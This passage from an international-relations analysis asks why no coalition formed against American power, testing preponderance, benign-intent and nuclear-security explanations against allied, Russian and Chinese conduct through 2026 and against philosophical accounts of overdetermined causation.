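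Some analysts doubt the change was as large as it sounded. In *Stop bargaining with Europe, start leaving*, Friedman and Graefrath (2026) call Trump's treatment of Europe "more bark than bite" and think the Europeans outmanoeuvred him. If they are right, European leaders may have had good reason to stay calm. But the benign-intent explanation depends on what governments expected, and the Danish assessment shows that one of them took the threats seriously.

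The other conditions for a fair test hold only approximately. Nuclear forces and the gap between the United States and its allies changed little between 2024 and 2026, but the gap between the United States and China had been narrowing since long before then. If allies now begin to balance, preponderance theorists could say that the shrinking American lead made it possible. A sudden change in allied policy soon after January 2025 would still point to American conduct, because the lead did not shrink suddenly at that time.

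### Walt's "predatory hegemon"

Stephen Walt, whose balance-of-threat theory underlies the benign-intent explanation, has made the fullest case that American conduct is now provoking resistance. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) defines the term as a dominant power that tries to gain more than the other side in every deal, whether with allies or rivals. It prefers a deal in which it gains and its partner loses to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. All great powers drive hard bargains with their enemies, but a benign hegemon avoids doing so with its allies where it can, because it thinks their prosperity makes it safer.

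Weaker states tolerate predation if they depend on the hegemon's market or need its protection from a worse power. Walt expects predation to weaken both kinds of dependence. China now imports nearly as much as the United States, and its share of the world's goods exports has risen to about 15 percent while the American share has fallen to 8, so countries under pressure can trade elsewhere. The threat to withdraw protection loses force sooner, because allies stop believing it if Washington never carries it out, and Washington has nothing left to threaten them with once it does. Leaders can also win votes by refusing to submit, as Mark Carney did in Canada in April 2025.

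In January 2026, three days after Carney spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Walt's *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) described former friends of the United States as distancing themselves, reducing their dependence, and making new arrangements with one another and possibly with American adversaries. Walt argues that balance-of-threat theory predicts this behavior. In his account, allies had stayed loyal after 1991 out of habit, as a hedge against uncertainty, because American protection was a good deal, and because Washington's worst impulses fell on other countries. Under Trump, he argues, protection became a worse deal and those impulses fell on allies too.

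Walt's claims vary in strength. *The Predatory Hegemon* rules out a "vast countervailing coalition" in the near future because the United States is too strong and too well placed geographically. Walt's *The United States Has Become a Rogue State*, from late March 2026, discusses what other countries could do about American conduct. AlterNet's *How Trump turned America into a 'rogue state'* summarises the advice as building alliances to offset American influence, which would be less necessary if states were already doing so on a large scale. Most of the behaviour Walt lists is also economic or diplomatic. Finding new export markets makes a government harder to coerce, but it does not meet any of the military tests of balancing.

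### What governments have signed and what they have said

Carney's speech at Davos on 20 January 2026 became the best-known call for resistance. He said the countries between the great powers could either compete with one another for favour or combine, and he urged them to act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." He proposed different coalitions for different issues, but no military bloc against the United States.

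Nine months later, on 30 October, Carney received the EU's leaders in Montreal. The joint statement by Canada and the European Union (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future", described as a "common prosperity and economic security space". Despite the name, its defence paragraphs contain no promise to fight for one another. In them, the two sides speed up a security partnership signed in June 2025 and address the arms industry, shipping, space and sabotage short of war. They welcome Canada's "interest" in joining more EU missions but only "take note" of a plan by Canada and some EU members for a defence bank. The one passage openly critical of Washington regrets American sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

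The statement also reaffirms Canada's commitment to Europe's eastern flank, from the Arctic to the Black Sea, where Russia is the threat. According to Höller's *At pivotal summit, Canadian-European security cooperation is a central focus* (2026), the proposed measures would give Canada and Europe more responsibility for their own security while reinforcing NATO. Carney is also seeking a form of "associate" EU membership, which was still under negotiation according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026).

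Talk of a European nuclear deterrent has gone further than it had in decades but has produced few binding results. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, about to become German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection, and President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending the French deterrent to other European countries. In July 2025 Macron and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a declaration that their nuclear forces would remain independent but could be coordinated. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls this a nuclear pact in a summary published alongside its *The trouble with FCAS*, and sees it as a sign that Europe is becoming a defence community. The declaration did not give Germany or Poland a guarantee comparable to the American one.

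In a Taipei Times column (2026), Andreas Kluth counts the mutual-defence pact that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed in September 2025 as part of the same rebalancing. Because it is a mutual-defence agreement, it comes closer to meeting the alliance test than anything in Europe. But it was signed eight days after an Israeli air strike on Qatar, and Pakistan also worries about India. Neither signatory described the United States as the enemy.

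| Step | Date | Status by early December 2026 | Main danger or dependence it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security partnership between Canada and the EU | June 2025 | Signed | Mainly Russia |
| NATO pledge to spend 5 percent of output on defence and related needs by 2035 | June 2025 | Agreed, at American urging | Russia |
| French and British nuclear declaration | July 2025 | Signed | Any "extreme threat" to Europe |
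| Saudi and Pakistani defence pact | September 2025 | Signed | Not named |
| EU trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and Mercosur | By January 2026 | Signed, by Walt's account | Reliance on the American market |
| Carney's call for middle powers to combine | January 2026 | Speech | Pressure from great powers |
| Alliance for the Future | October 2026 | Joint statement | Economic dependence, and Russia |
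| Canadian associate membership of the EU | October 2026 | Under negotiation | Economic dependence |

The signed military agreements mostly concern Russia, while the most direct responses to American pressure concern trade. Carney's speech came closest to a general call to resist, but ten months later it has not led to a military agreement against the United States.

### Is Europe arming against Russia or against the United States?

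European governments are spending much more on defence. A higher German budget would be the most obvious sign of balancing if its purpose were to check American power, but Europeans may instead be arming against Russia because they expect less American help. John Mearsheimer made a version of this argument in 2001, when he wrote that allies were becoming more independent because they feared that the United States would prove unreliable. On this view, Europeans fear having too little American power in Europe, whereas a balancing state would fear too much.

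European defence planners describe their aim as defence against Russia. In June 2026 the Centre for European Reform's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* reported that several European intelligence agencies thought Russia might attack a NATO member by 2030 to test the alliance, while the United States was pulling back. The EU's own security research institute, EUISS (2026), called Russia the "pacing threat", the one that should set the size and speed of Europe's preparations, and did not want Europe to copy everything the American military does. ECFR's *Making defence European again* (2026) proposes keeping NATO's command structure for military operations and having Europeans defend themselves "with America where possible". A state preparing to oppose the United States would be unlikely to plan to fight through a command that the United States has always led.

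European governments could have left another motive out of their published plans, since none gains by naming the United States as an enemy while it still depends on American intelligence and weapons. Comparing countries helps to test for such a motive. An ECFR poll of 19,481 people in 15 countries, reported in B.T.'s *Undersøgelse* (2026), asked whether the United States would defend their country if it were attacked. Poles were the most confident, at 37 percent, and Spaniards the least, at 12 percent. If distrust of the United States were driving rearmament, Spain should be arming hardest. But Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its output on defence in 2025, the highest share in NATO, while Spain spent about 2 percent and rejected the alliance's new target. Poland borders Russian territory, and Spain is at the other end of the continent. This pattern fits fear of Russia much better than fear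 of the United States, although two countries are too few to settle the matter and Poles may express confidence in the United States partly because they need it so badly.

Walt notes that European defence spending was also rising well before Trump's re-election, and he credits the increase at least as much to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as to Trump. American presidents of both parties had asked for the increase. NATO members did what Trump had demanded when they adopted the 5 percent pledge, so the pledge is almost useless as evidence that they were balancing against him.

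Public opinion has moved further than policy. Only 11 percent of people in the ECFR poll regarded the United States as an ally, down from 16 percent six months earlier and 22 percent in November 2024. A quarter called it a rival or an adversary and about half called it a necessary partner, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026). The question about defence measures fear that the Americans will not help, while the question about rivals and adversaries comes closer to measuring fear of the Americans themselves. Majorities in all 15 countries believed the United States would not help. Only a minority overall saw it as a rival or adversary, though CBS reported that this view was more common in Denmark, France, Spain and Switzerland.

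*Home alone* (Kobzova and Zerka, 2026), the study that presents the poll, found Europeans willing to go much further than before to defend themselves, yet still optimistic about the United States. ThePrint's *Only 11% of Europeans across 15 countries see US as an ally* (2026) reported that majorities in every country except Bulgaria expected relations to improve once Trump left office. Most of the European public evidently disagreed with Walt, who had written that allies' hope of outlasting Trump was "now shattered, especially in Europe". People who expect the danger to pass in January 2029 have a good reason not to start an expensive military contest that would last for decades.

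### Greenland and Canada

Denmark's conduct over Greenland is much harder to explain by fear of Russia. In January 2026 Danish soldiers flew to the island with explosives and supplies of blood, the Danish broadcaster DR reported (The Journal, *Denmark planned to blow up runways in Greenland*, 2026). They were to destroy the runways if the United States attacked, so that American aircraft could not land. DR said it had seen the operations order, dated 13 January (Fox News, 2026). Other European countries sent soldiers, ships and aircraft. Egger (2026) reports in *This is how seriously Denmark has prepared for Trump's Greenland attack* that the aim was to make a sudden annexation as unattractive as possible.

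This was a military effort by several allies to limit the United States. It was too small and brief to meet the alliance or parity tests, but it partly meets the broad test. It also fits the sea-power argument, because a territorial claim prompted it, while Brazil, Japan and the EU had sent no troops in response to tariffs.

The episode counts against the claim that American strength makes resistance pointless. Denmark could not have defeated an American invasion, but it could make one slower and bloodier and force Washington to fight troops from several allied countries. This cost Denmark far less than matching American forces would have. On 21 January Trump said that the United States "won't use force". Sky News' *Denmark sent explosives to blow up Greenland runways amid Trump invasion threat* (2026) credits both the public deployment and European diplomacy, though nobody outside the White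 House can say how much either contributed.

Denmark did not turn this into a lasting policy of military opposition. In autumn 2025, when Trump's claim to Greenland was already public, it had chosen a French and Italian air-defence system over an American one, but then announced it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. The F-35 depends on American spare parts and software, so a government that expected a war with the United States would not choose to buy more of them.

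Canada, which shares a land border of almost 9,000 kilometres with the United States, also faced talk of annexation. Its main response was to look for other customers and partners, and it did not fortify the border. Carney set a goal of doubling exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, signed a trade deal with Indonesia and went to Beijing to form a "strategic partnership" with China. Preponderance explains this choice well, because no army Canada could afford would stop an American invasion, while more trade with Europe and Asia reduces the harm from tariffs. Canadian leaders may also have expected economic pressure rather than an invasion, in which case new markets were the right defence.

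### Why the response has been slow

For most of 2025 the threatened allies tried to please Trump. South Korea's president gave him a gold crown, and Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs. In July EU leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping he would keep supporting Ukraine.

Walt told Kluth that this was not much of a surprise, because "reacting against the US as a threat is costly" and because the number of countries affected created a "collective-action problem". But cost and collective action are the mechanisms of the preponderance explanation. If governments that feel threatened still hold back for these reasons, they might have held back earlier for the same reasons, and their trust in the United States would have mattered less than Walt's theory implies. Walt can answer that threat determines whether states want to balance and cost determines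 how quickly they do so. This is sensible, but without a limit on how long the delay can last, any amount of inaction would be consistent with it.

The EU's trade deal suggests that the need for American protection against Russia also outweighed a loss of trust. This motive applies best to Poland and the Baltic states and hardly at all to Brazil, whose government refused to pardon former president Jair Bolsonaro even after Trump imposed a 40 percent tariff.

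In July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the head of policy at the Pentagon, dismissed the idea of a coalition of middle powers. His government has an interest in discouraging one, so this is poor evidence of what Canada or Germany will do. Walt's doubts are better evidence because they count against the theory's apparent success. He told Kluth that a NATO without the United States would probably not ally with China. Without China, a coalition would lack the only state that comes close to the United States in both economic and military strength, and many of its members would want protection from both Russia and China.

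### When the test can be read

Past coalitions took years to form, even against states that were conquering their neighbours. Napoleon took power in 1799, but Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight him at the same time until 1813. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and the Franco-Russian alliance came into force in 1894. Germany passed its first big naval law in 1898, but Britain did not settle its colonial disputes with France until 1904 and with Russia until 1907. Hitler had ruled for six years when Britain gave its guarantee to Poland. In an interview on The International Security Podcast, Walt stressed that such coalitions are difficult to organise, although they eventually helped to defeat the states that sought regional dominance.

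By that standard, the 23 months since Trump's return are too short for the absence of an alliance to mean much. Military forces take even longer to change, because a new class of submarine or a satellite network can take a decade or more. Early signs of an alliance should appear sooner. France and Russia had drafted a military convention by 1892, two years after Russia's treaty with Germany lapsed. Comparable signs today would be joint war plans for defending Greenland or Canada against an American attack, limits on American use of European bases, or a permanent European command for operations that Washington opposes. EU members would need forces and plans but no new treaty, since the existing one obliges them to help a member under attack and makes no exception for an American attacker.

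Benign intent would gain clear support if several wealthy states took such steps after concluding that the United States might attack or coerce them, while American power remained about as great as it was in 2024. The support would be stronger if their military efforts continued after a settlement with Russia. Private records or reliable reporting would instead favour preponderance if they showed that these governments had feared American coercion for several years but judged resistance too expensive. If the governments only expected the next president to behave better, the test would be weak, as it was in 2003.

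Waiting indefinitely would make the theory as hard to refute as Waltz's undated forecast. In 2006, thirteen years after predicting that new great powers would emerge, Layne suggested that China's rise might be gradually fulfilling his prediction. The early 2030s are a fairer deadline. By then a new American president will have either dropped the threats or kept them, and a government that started arming in 2026 will have had time to show which country it was arming against.

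## Testing power and nuclear security as the gap narrowed

American policy towards allies changed abruptly in 2025, but the balance of economic and military power has shifted gradually over three decades, and improvements in American weapons have threatened Russian and Chinese nuclear forces for more than twenty years. If American preponderance prevented balancing, other states should balance more as the American lead shrinks. If nuclear security prevented it, a state that begins to doubt its ability to retaliate should repair its nuclear forces before it looks for allies. Russia and China are the best test cases because neither trusted the United States or depended on it for protection.

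### How far the gap has closed

China's economy is smaller than the American one at market exchange rates but larger at purchasing power parity (PPP), according to *Unpacking China's GDP* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Market rates measure what a country's output would buy on world markets. PPP adjusts for local prices, so it gives more weight to countries where wages and goods are cheap.

| Share of world total, in percent | Mid-1990s | About 2008 | 2025 |
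|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GDP at market rates | 25 | 23 | 26 |
| China, GDP at market rates | 2 | 7 | 16.5 |
| United States, GDP at PPP | 19.7 (1992) | 17.1 (2010) | 14.6 |
| China, GDP at PPP | 4.0 (1992) | 12.7 (2010) | 19.6 |
| United States, military spending | Just under 40 | 41.5 | 33 |
| China, military spending | Under 2 | 5.8 | 12 |

The PPP shares come from *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), a working paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisers based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) data. The American share at market rates for 2025 is calculated from the world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The Chinese share is a Wall Street Journal figure reported in NTD's *China's Share of Global GDP Shrinks to 16.5 Percent* (2026), and the market-rate shares for earlier years are rounded World Bank figures. The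 latest military shares are from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, and those for 2008 are from an older SIPRI ranking. The military trend is approximate because SIPRI revises old figures and warns against combining different editions of its data.

In 1995 the United States spent about twenty times as much on its military as China did. It spent about seven times as much in 2008, 3.2 times as much in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 exaggerates the trend because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and the United States approved no new supplementary military aid for Ukraine in 2025.

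The change matters most for which countries could together match the United States. In 2006 no coalition could have equalled the American economy without several American allies. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives Russia 3.4 percent of world output at PPP, so Russia and China together now have 23 percent, well above the American share. At market exchange rates they have only about 18 percent, against 26 percent for the United States. They account for less than 19 percent of the world's military spending, while NATO's 32 members account for 55 percent.

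### What Russia and China did as it closed

China's military spending rose 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while American spending rose 11 percent. By SIPRI's count, Chinese spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run of any country, and the 7.4 percent increase in 2025 was the largest in a decade. China also began buying different weapons. Its leaders had put off aircraft carriers while American power seemed overwhelming, but they commissioned their first in 2012 and a third in November 2025. SIPRI reports that a new strategic bomber, the H-20, reached initial operational capability in 2025.

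This sequence fits the preponderance explanation, because China waited until the gap had narrowed before buying weapons for use far from home. China's military budget fits less well, because it grew at roughly the pace of the economy. It was 1.7 percent of output in 2025, the same as its average for 2016–24. If Chinese leaders had been holding back because success looked impossible, that share should have risen as success came to look more likely.

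Russia's military spending nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 7.5 percent of output. Most of the increase followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it mainly reflects a war against a neighbour.

Russia and China also moved closer. After Western governments imposed sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, Russia signed a thirty-year gas contract with China and agreed to sell it advanced air-defence missiles and fighters, which it had long been reluctant to do. The two navies exercised together in the Mediterranean in 2015 and the Baltic in 2017, and their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019. On 4 February 2022, twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, declared a friendship with "no limits" and opposed further NATO enlargement.

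None of these agreements contains a promise of mutual defence. The 2001 friendship treaty, which the two governments extended in 2021, still obliges them only to consult. Chinese companies have sold Russia much of the electronics and machinery its arms factories need, but the Chinese army has stayed out of the war.

Russia signed a mutual-defence treaty with North Korea in June 2024, and North Korean soldiers later fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. The treaty comes closer to meeting the alliance test than any Russian agreement with China. But North Korea is not a major power, and Russia needed shells and soldiers for Ukraine rather than help checking American power worldwide. A coalition able to do that would have to include China.

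### Is the world still unipolar?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that unipolarity had weakened but not ended, although many commentators by then thought it was over. They describe a change from "total unipolarity" after the Cold War to "partial unipolarity" today, because China has closed much of the economic gap but far less of the military and technological one.

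They think GDP exaggerates China's strength. The economist Luis Martinez used satellite measurements of lights at night to estimate that Chinese growth in recent decades was about a third lower than official figures show. Brooks examined the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that American firms earned the largest share of profits in 74 percent of industries and Chinese firms in 11 percent. In high-technology industries, American firms took 53 percent of the profits and Chinese firms 6 percent. China's income from patents and other intellectual property grew from less than $1 billion in 2014 to almost $12 billion in 2021, but the United States was receiving $125 billion a year.

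Brooks and Wohlforth measure military power by "command of the commons", Barry Posen's term for control of the air, the open sea and space. They count 13 kinds of equipment that this control requires, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport aircraft. China has less than a fifth of the American total in eight of them and more than a third in only two, military satellites and the group of cruisers and destroyers. There is also a gap in quality, since China cannot track the 68 American nuclear submarines, while the US Navy can track China's 12 in deep water. They think closing these gaps would take decades, whereas Germany needed only a few years before 1914 to build a fleet that could compete technologically with Britain's.

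By these measures, the evidence fits the preponderance explanation. The American lead has shrunk somewhat and Russia and China have become somewhat bolder, but the lead is still large and nobody has built a global counterweight.

The military measure, however, is partly circular. Preponderance is supposed to explain why other states do not build forces with global reach. If we measure it by counting those forces, the lead will disappear only after a rival has already balanced, and a rival that holds back for any other reason will seem to confirm the theory. Output, profits and patent income are fairer measures because a country can have them without having decided to arm. Brooks and Wohlforth also cite the absence of balancing as evidence that the world is still unipolar, so we cannot then use it as evidence that unipolarity prevents balancing.

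They also concede a point to the benign-intent explanation. China may never seek command of the commons, they write, because American policy is unlikely to frighten it as much as the Cold War frightened the United States, which built its global forces in response. If governments pay for such forces only when they are very afraid, China's decision not to build them is weak evidence that it couldn't afford them.

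Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, sets a lower standard by comparing today's states with past great powers, many of which were much weaker than the leading state of their time. Lind concludes that a state can compete dangerously without reaching parity, that China is a superpower by most measures, and that Russia and India are not great powers. *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind 2025) again identifies the United States and China as the only two great powers. By this standard, China is already strong enough to compete, and its regional build-up is the balancing that the preponderance explanation predicts. The missing coalition is also less puzzling, because China has no other great power to ally with against the United States.

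The prediction is least accurate if we measure power by output at PPP. China overtook the United States on that measure between 2010 and 2020, yet it has neither raised the military share of its output nor signed a new defence treaty. Russia presents the opposite problem because it balanced before American military superiority had ended. Korolev takes this as a sign that the nature of American dominance had changed. A test based on the power gap therefore needs a measure of power and a definition of balancing chosen beforehand, because changing either can reverse the result.

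### Threats to the ability to retaliate

Counterforce weapons threaten a second-strike capability by destroying an enemy's missiles, submarines and bombers before it can use them, and missile defences threaten it by intercepting any missiles the enemy still launches. Together they are especially dangerous, because a defence far too small to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

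The American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads each. Such missiles are a relatively cheap way to overwhelm a defence. Russia's response was otherwise mild. It did not ask China for an alliance, and a few weeks earlier it had signed a new arms treaty with the United States and joined a new council with NATO. The United States was planning only a few dozen interceptors, and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

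The 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press gave Russia a stronger reason to worry, because the surprise American attack they modelled had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. American missiles had become more accurate, while Russia's submarines rarely left port and its warning network had gaps. China's small force of fixed missiles was even more vulnerable. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in the Stimson Center report *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, point out that Lieber and Press were then describing this advantage, not recommending it. Lieber and Press had also warned that fear of a first strike might push an adversary into rash moves.

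Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister of Russia, predicted that the study would drive Russia and China to cooperate on nuclear and missile technology. Russia mostly repaired its own forces instead. It introduced a new mobile missile in 2010 and a class of missile submarine in 2013. In March 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty. One of these, the Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed, entered service in December 2019. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon. A new heavy missile, the Sarmat, has had more trouble, and a failed test in September 2024 apparently destroyed its launch silo.

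Russia's conduct is close to what the nuclear explanation predicts. It restored its deterrent first, and its closer relationship with China after 2014 followed economic sanctions rather than a new missile defence. The two countries did cooperate to some extent in the way Gaidar expected. In 2019 Putin said Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, which could allow China to launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them. This made China's deterrent more secure without committing Russia to defend China.

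China responded more slowly. It deployed mobile solid-fuel missiles in the late 2000s and began submarine patrols in the 2010s, but its warhead stockpile grew little before 2020. The Pentagon estimates that it rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s at the end of 2024 and will exceed 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them.

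The growth of China's arsenal fits the nuclear explanation, but its timing is hard to explain. China does not need 1,000 warheads to meet Waltz's standard for deterrence, and if the stricter standard is right, it was vulnerable for almost two decades after 2002 and should have expanded its arsenal sooner. Chinese leaders may have considered mobile missiles and submarines sufficient until American sensors and interceptors improved. They may also want a larger arsenal to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, in which case the build-up serves a wider aim than survival.

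The pressure on both arsenals has since grown. In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. Earlier administrations had said their homeland defences were for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, but Golden Dome is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan in May 2025 but made no military promises to each other. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired. China has refused to join talks on limits. Preble and Ruiz report that China considers its force barely sufficient and argues that it should not be capped until the larger powers reduce theirs.

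### Did nuclear weapons end great-power competition?

The nuclear explanation assumes that a government with a secure arsenal has little reason to compete further. Lieber and Press disputed this in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), arguing that if nuclear weapons made states safe, those states would not still be competing as hard as earlier great powers did. Brendan Green also disputed it in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), where he found that late in the Cold War the United States stopped accepting mutual vulnerability and sought superiority over the Soviet Union. Green and Austin Long had also argued that second-strike forces are more vulnerable than most theorists assume, which makes it rational to compete for an advantage.

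Some of Lieber and Press's evidence counts against Waltz's low standard for deterrence. They divide the growth of the Soviet arsenal into stages. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had enough weapons to make a nuclear attack on it risky, but the United States still planned an overwhelming pre-emptive strike if war seemed imminent. American planners became more cautious only in the 1960s, once the Soviet Union could certainly retaliate. China's force in the 1990s was more like the Soviet force of the 1950s.

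In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) accept for the sake of argument that the United States may soon be able to disarm a rival. They object to the conclusions the book draws from past competition. Throughout the Cold War, American military planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but political leaders made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one, even though American forces were vastly superior at the time.

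Craig and Amadae also deny that a policy's survival for decades proves it is rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years, and most historians now consider this a mistake that owed more to domestic politics than to strategy. They argue that the American plans for fighting a nuclear war, which President Jimmy Carter endorsed in a 1980 directive, were also a political choice, not a response to new Soviet weapons. After 1991, in their view, Russian and Chinese second-strike forces made it too dangerous for the United States to invade either country or even seriously coerce it.

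This reply is more convincing about war than about balancing. Leaders who make concessions to avoid nuclear war may still buy aircraft carriers and look for allies, and the nuclear explanation has to explain why they would not. But much of the evidence that Lieber, Press and Green offer concerns the United States, which was usually the stronger side. That evidence shows that a well-protected state may want superiority, but it doesn't show that Russia or China felt unsafe in 1995.

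In early June 2021, Craig and Amadae described China as committed to a basic deterrent. That description was outdated before the end of the month, when researchers announced that they had found the first silo field. Craig and Amadae had also predicted that China would respond if the United States threatened its ability to retaliate. China's build-up is consistent with that prediction, although it is still unclear how much of it American weapons caused.

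Preble and Ruiz argue that once a state can retaliate with devastating effect, more nuclear weapons do not make it more secure. They mainly dispute Matthew Kroenig's argument that the state with nuclear superiority has the advantage in a crisis. They quote President John F. Kennedy, who asked on 16 October 1962 about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, "What difference does it make?", since the Soviet Union could already devastate the United States. They also cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that nuclear-armed states succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts to coerce opponents without nuclear weapons, compared with 33 percent for states that had no nuclear weapons themselves.

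Preble and Ruiz draw on the political scientist Alexandre Debs to explain why the United States kept seeking superiority. Because nuclear crises are so rare, leaders cannot easily tell which policies work, and they follow whatever experts regard as competent. Once experts regarded seeking superiority as competent, a president who stopped would have looked negligent. If this is right, decades of competition need not mean that nuclear states felt insecure. But a government that seeks superiority out of habit looks much like one that seeks it out of fear, so the motive cannot be inferred from the competition alone.

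Two other points in the report limit what it can prove. Preble and Ruiz insist that every crisis is unique and cannot support general laws, which also applies to the lesson they draw from Cuba. They also acknowledge that a survivable arsenal needs constant revision to withstand cyberattacks, interference and interception as well as a first strike. The number of weapons needed therefore changes as the other side's technology improves, and two governments that want only to be safe could still end up in an arms race. An arms race confined to nuclear forces and the means of protecting them would fit the nuclear explanation, but China's carriers are harder to reconcile with it.

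### Three causes changing together

After 2014 the American lead over China kept shrinking, while trust fell and Russian and Chinese retaliatory forces came under new pressure. The sanctions over Crimea, American tariffs on China from 2018 and American limits on exports of advanced chips from October 2022 gave Russian or Chinese leaders reason to expect economic coercion. The United States also opened a missile-defence site in Romania in 2016 and, in 2019, left the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. A Chinese missile silo built in 2021 could therefore reflect China's growing strength, growing fear of the United States or doubts about its old deterrent.

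The Russian case makes these causes slightly easier to separate. Sanyal and colleagues put Russia's share of world output at 3.5 percent in 2010 and 3.4 percent in 2025, so its gap with the United States narrowed only because the American share fell. Russia's military effort still rose sharply. A smaller American lead is therefore a weak explanation for Russian behaviour, unless Russian leaders were counting on China's strength. The main changes in Russian policy came with the disputes over Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. This timing fits the benign-intent explanation and Monteiro's condition that the United States must not disturb the regional status quo, but it also fits a Russian government that wanted to control its neighbour whatever the United States did.

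In China's case the causes are much harder to separate. Monteiro's other condition is that the United States must not obstruct a major power's economic growth, and the tariffs and chip controls arguably violated it. The military share of Chinese output did not rise in response, which counts somewhat against Monteiro's argument, although large weapons programmes take years to show up in budgets. The types of weapon China has bought are a better guide to motive than total spending, but they suggest several motives. Silos and missile submarines protect its ability to retaliate, short-range missiles opposite Taiwan serve a local dispute, and aircraft carriers are most useful to a country that expects to compete farther from home.

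## Weighing the evidence when each cause might have been enough

In the early 1990s Russia and China had nuclear weapons, the United States was far stronger than any other state, and most governments did not expect it to attack or coerce them. All three proposed causes of the missing coalition were therefore largely present. If each would have been enough on its own, the outcome was overdetermined. The usual way to identify a cause is to ask what would have happened without it, but that test would be misleading in this case because the remaining causes would still have prevented a coalition.

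### Why removing one cause may change nothing

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. The forest burns down, and either match alone would have been enough. Courts often decide causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under this test, neither arsonist caused the fire, because the other's match would have burned the forest anyway.

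The absence of a coalition may be a similar case. If Russia and China had had no nuclear weapons in 1993, the American lead might still have made a coalition look hopeless. If the lead had been small, their nuclear weapons might have made a coalition unnecessary. If the United States had behaved more aggressively, its strength and their arsenals might still have kept them from combining. Removing any one cause might therefore not have produced a coalition, but that would not make all three irrelevant. A supporter of one explanation also cannot use this result to dismiss the other two, because it applies equally to the favoured one.

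Weighing these causes also requires a specific alternative for comparison. In the symposium that Simms introduced, Erik Voeten distinguishes two easily confused counterfactuals, one in which states did not want to balance and one in which power was distributed differently. Without the American lead, the world might have had two superpowers or five great powers. Voeten adds that the United States might have wanted different things in such a world, so removing its lead could also change how threatening it seemed.

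*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) introduced a looser idea of a cause. Experts may conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire, even though an overturned oil stove could also have started one and the short circuit would have done nothing without flammable material nearby. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Monteiro's argument has this form, because in it a nuclear arsenal removes the reason to balance only when combined with American accommodation.

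But Mackie also thought that when people say one thing caused another, they usually imply that no other sufficient condition was present. In the early 1990s, others may well have been present. In a later book he defined a cause as something necessary in the circumstances, and *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* records that he immediately had to admit that overdetermination was a problem for it.

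In one of Mackie's examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper is injured and cannot bat, and the substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either the missing batting or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury that caused both was. American restraint may have had a similar role, since it is the whole of the benign-intent explanation and half of Monteiro's. If the United States had abandoned restraint, neither explanation would have applied, and only the size of the American lead could still have prevented a coalition.

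David Lewis, whose 1973 theory has dominated the modern philosophical debate, treated one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them and each would not have happened without the one before. Halpern and Pearl object that some effects do not depend on their causes even through a chain. Their own definition lets an investigator change other conditions before applying the test. To test the first match, the investigator imagines that the second arsonist never dropped a match. The forest then burns only if the first match is lit, so the first match was a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second match was a cause too. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the definition rules out any imagined change that would save the forest even with the match being tested still lit.

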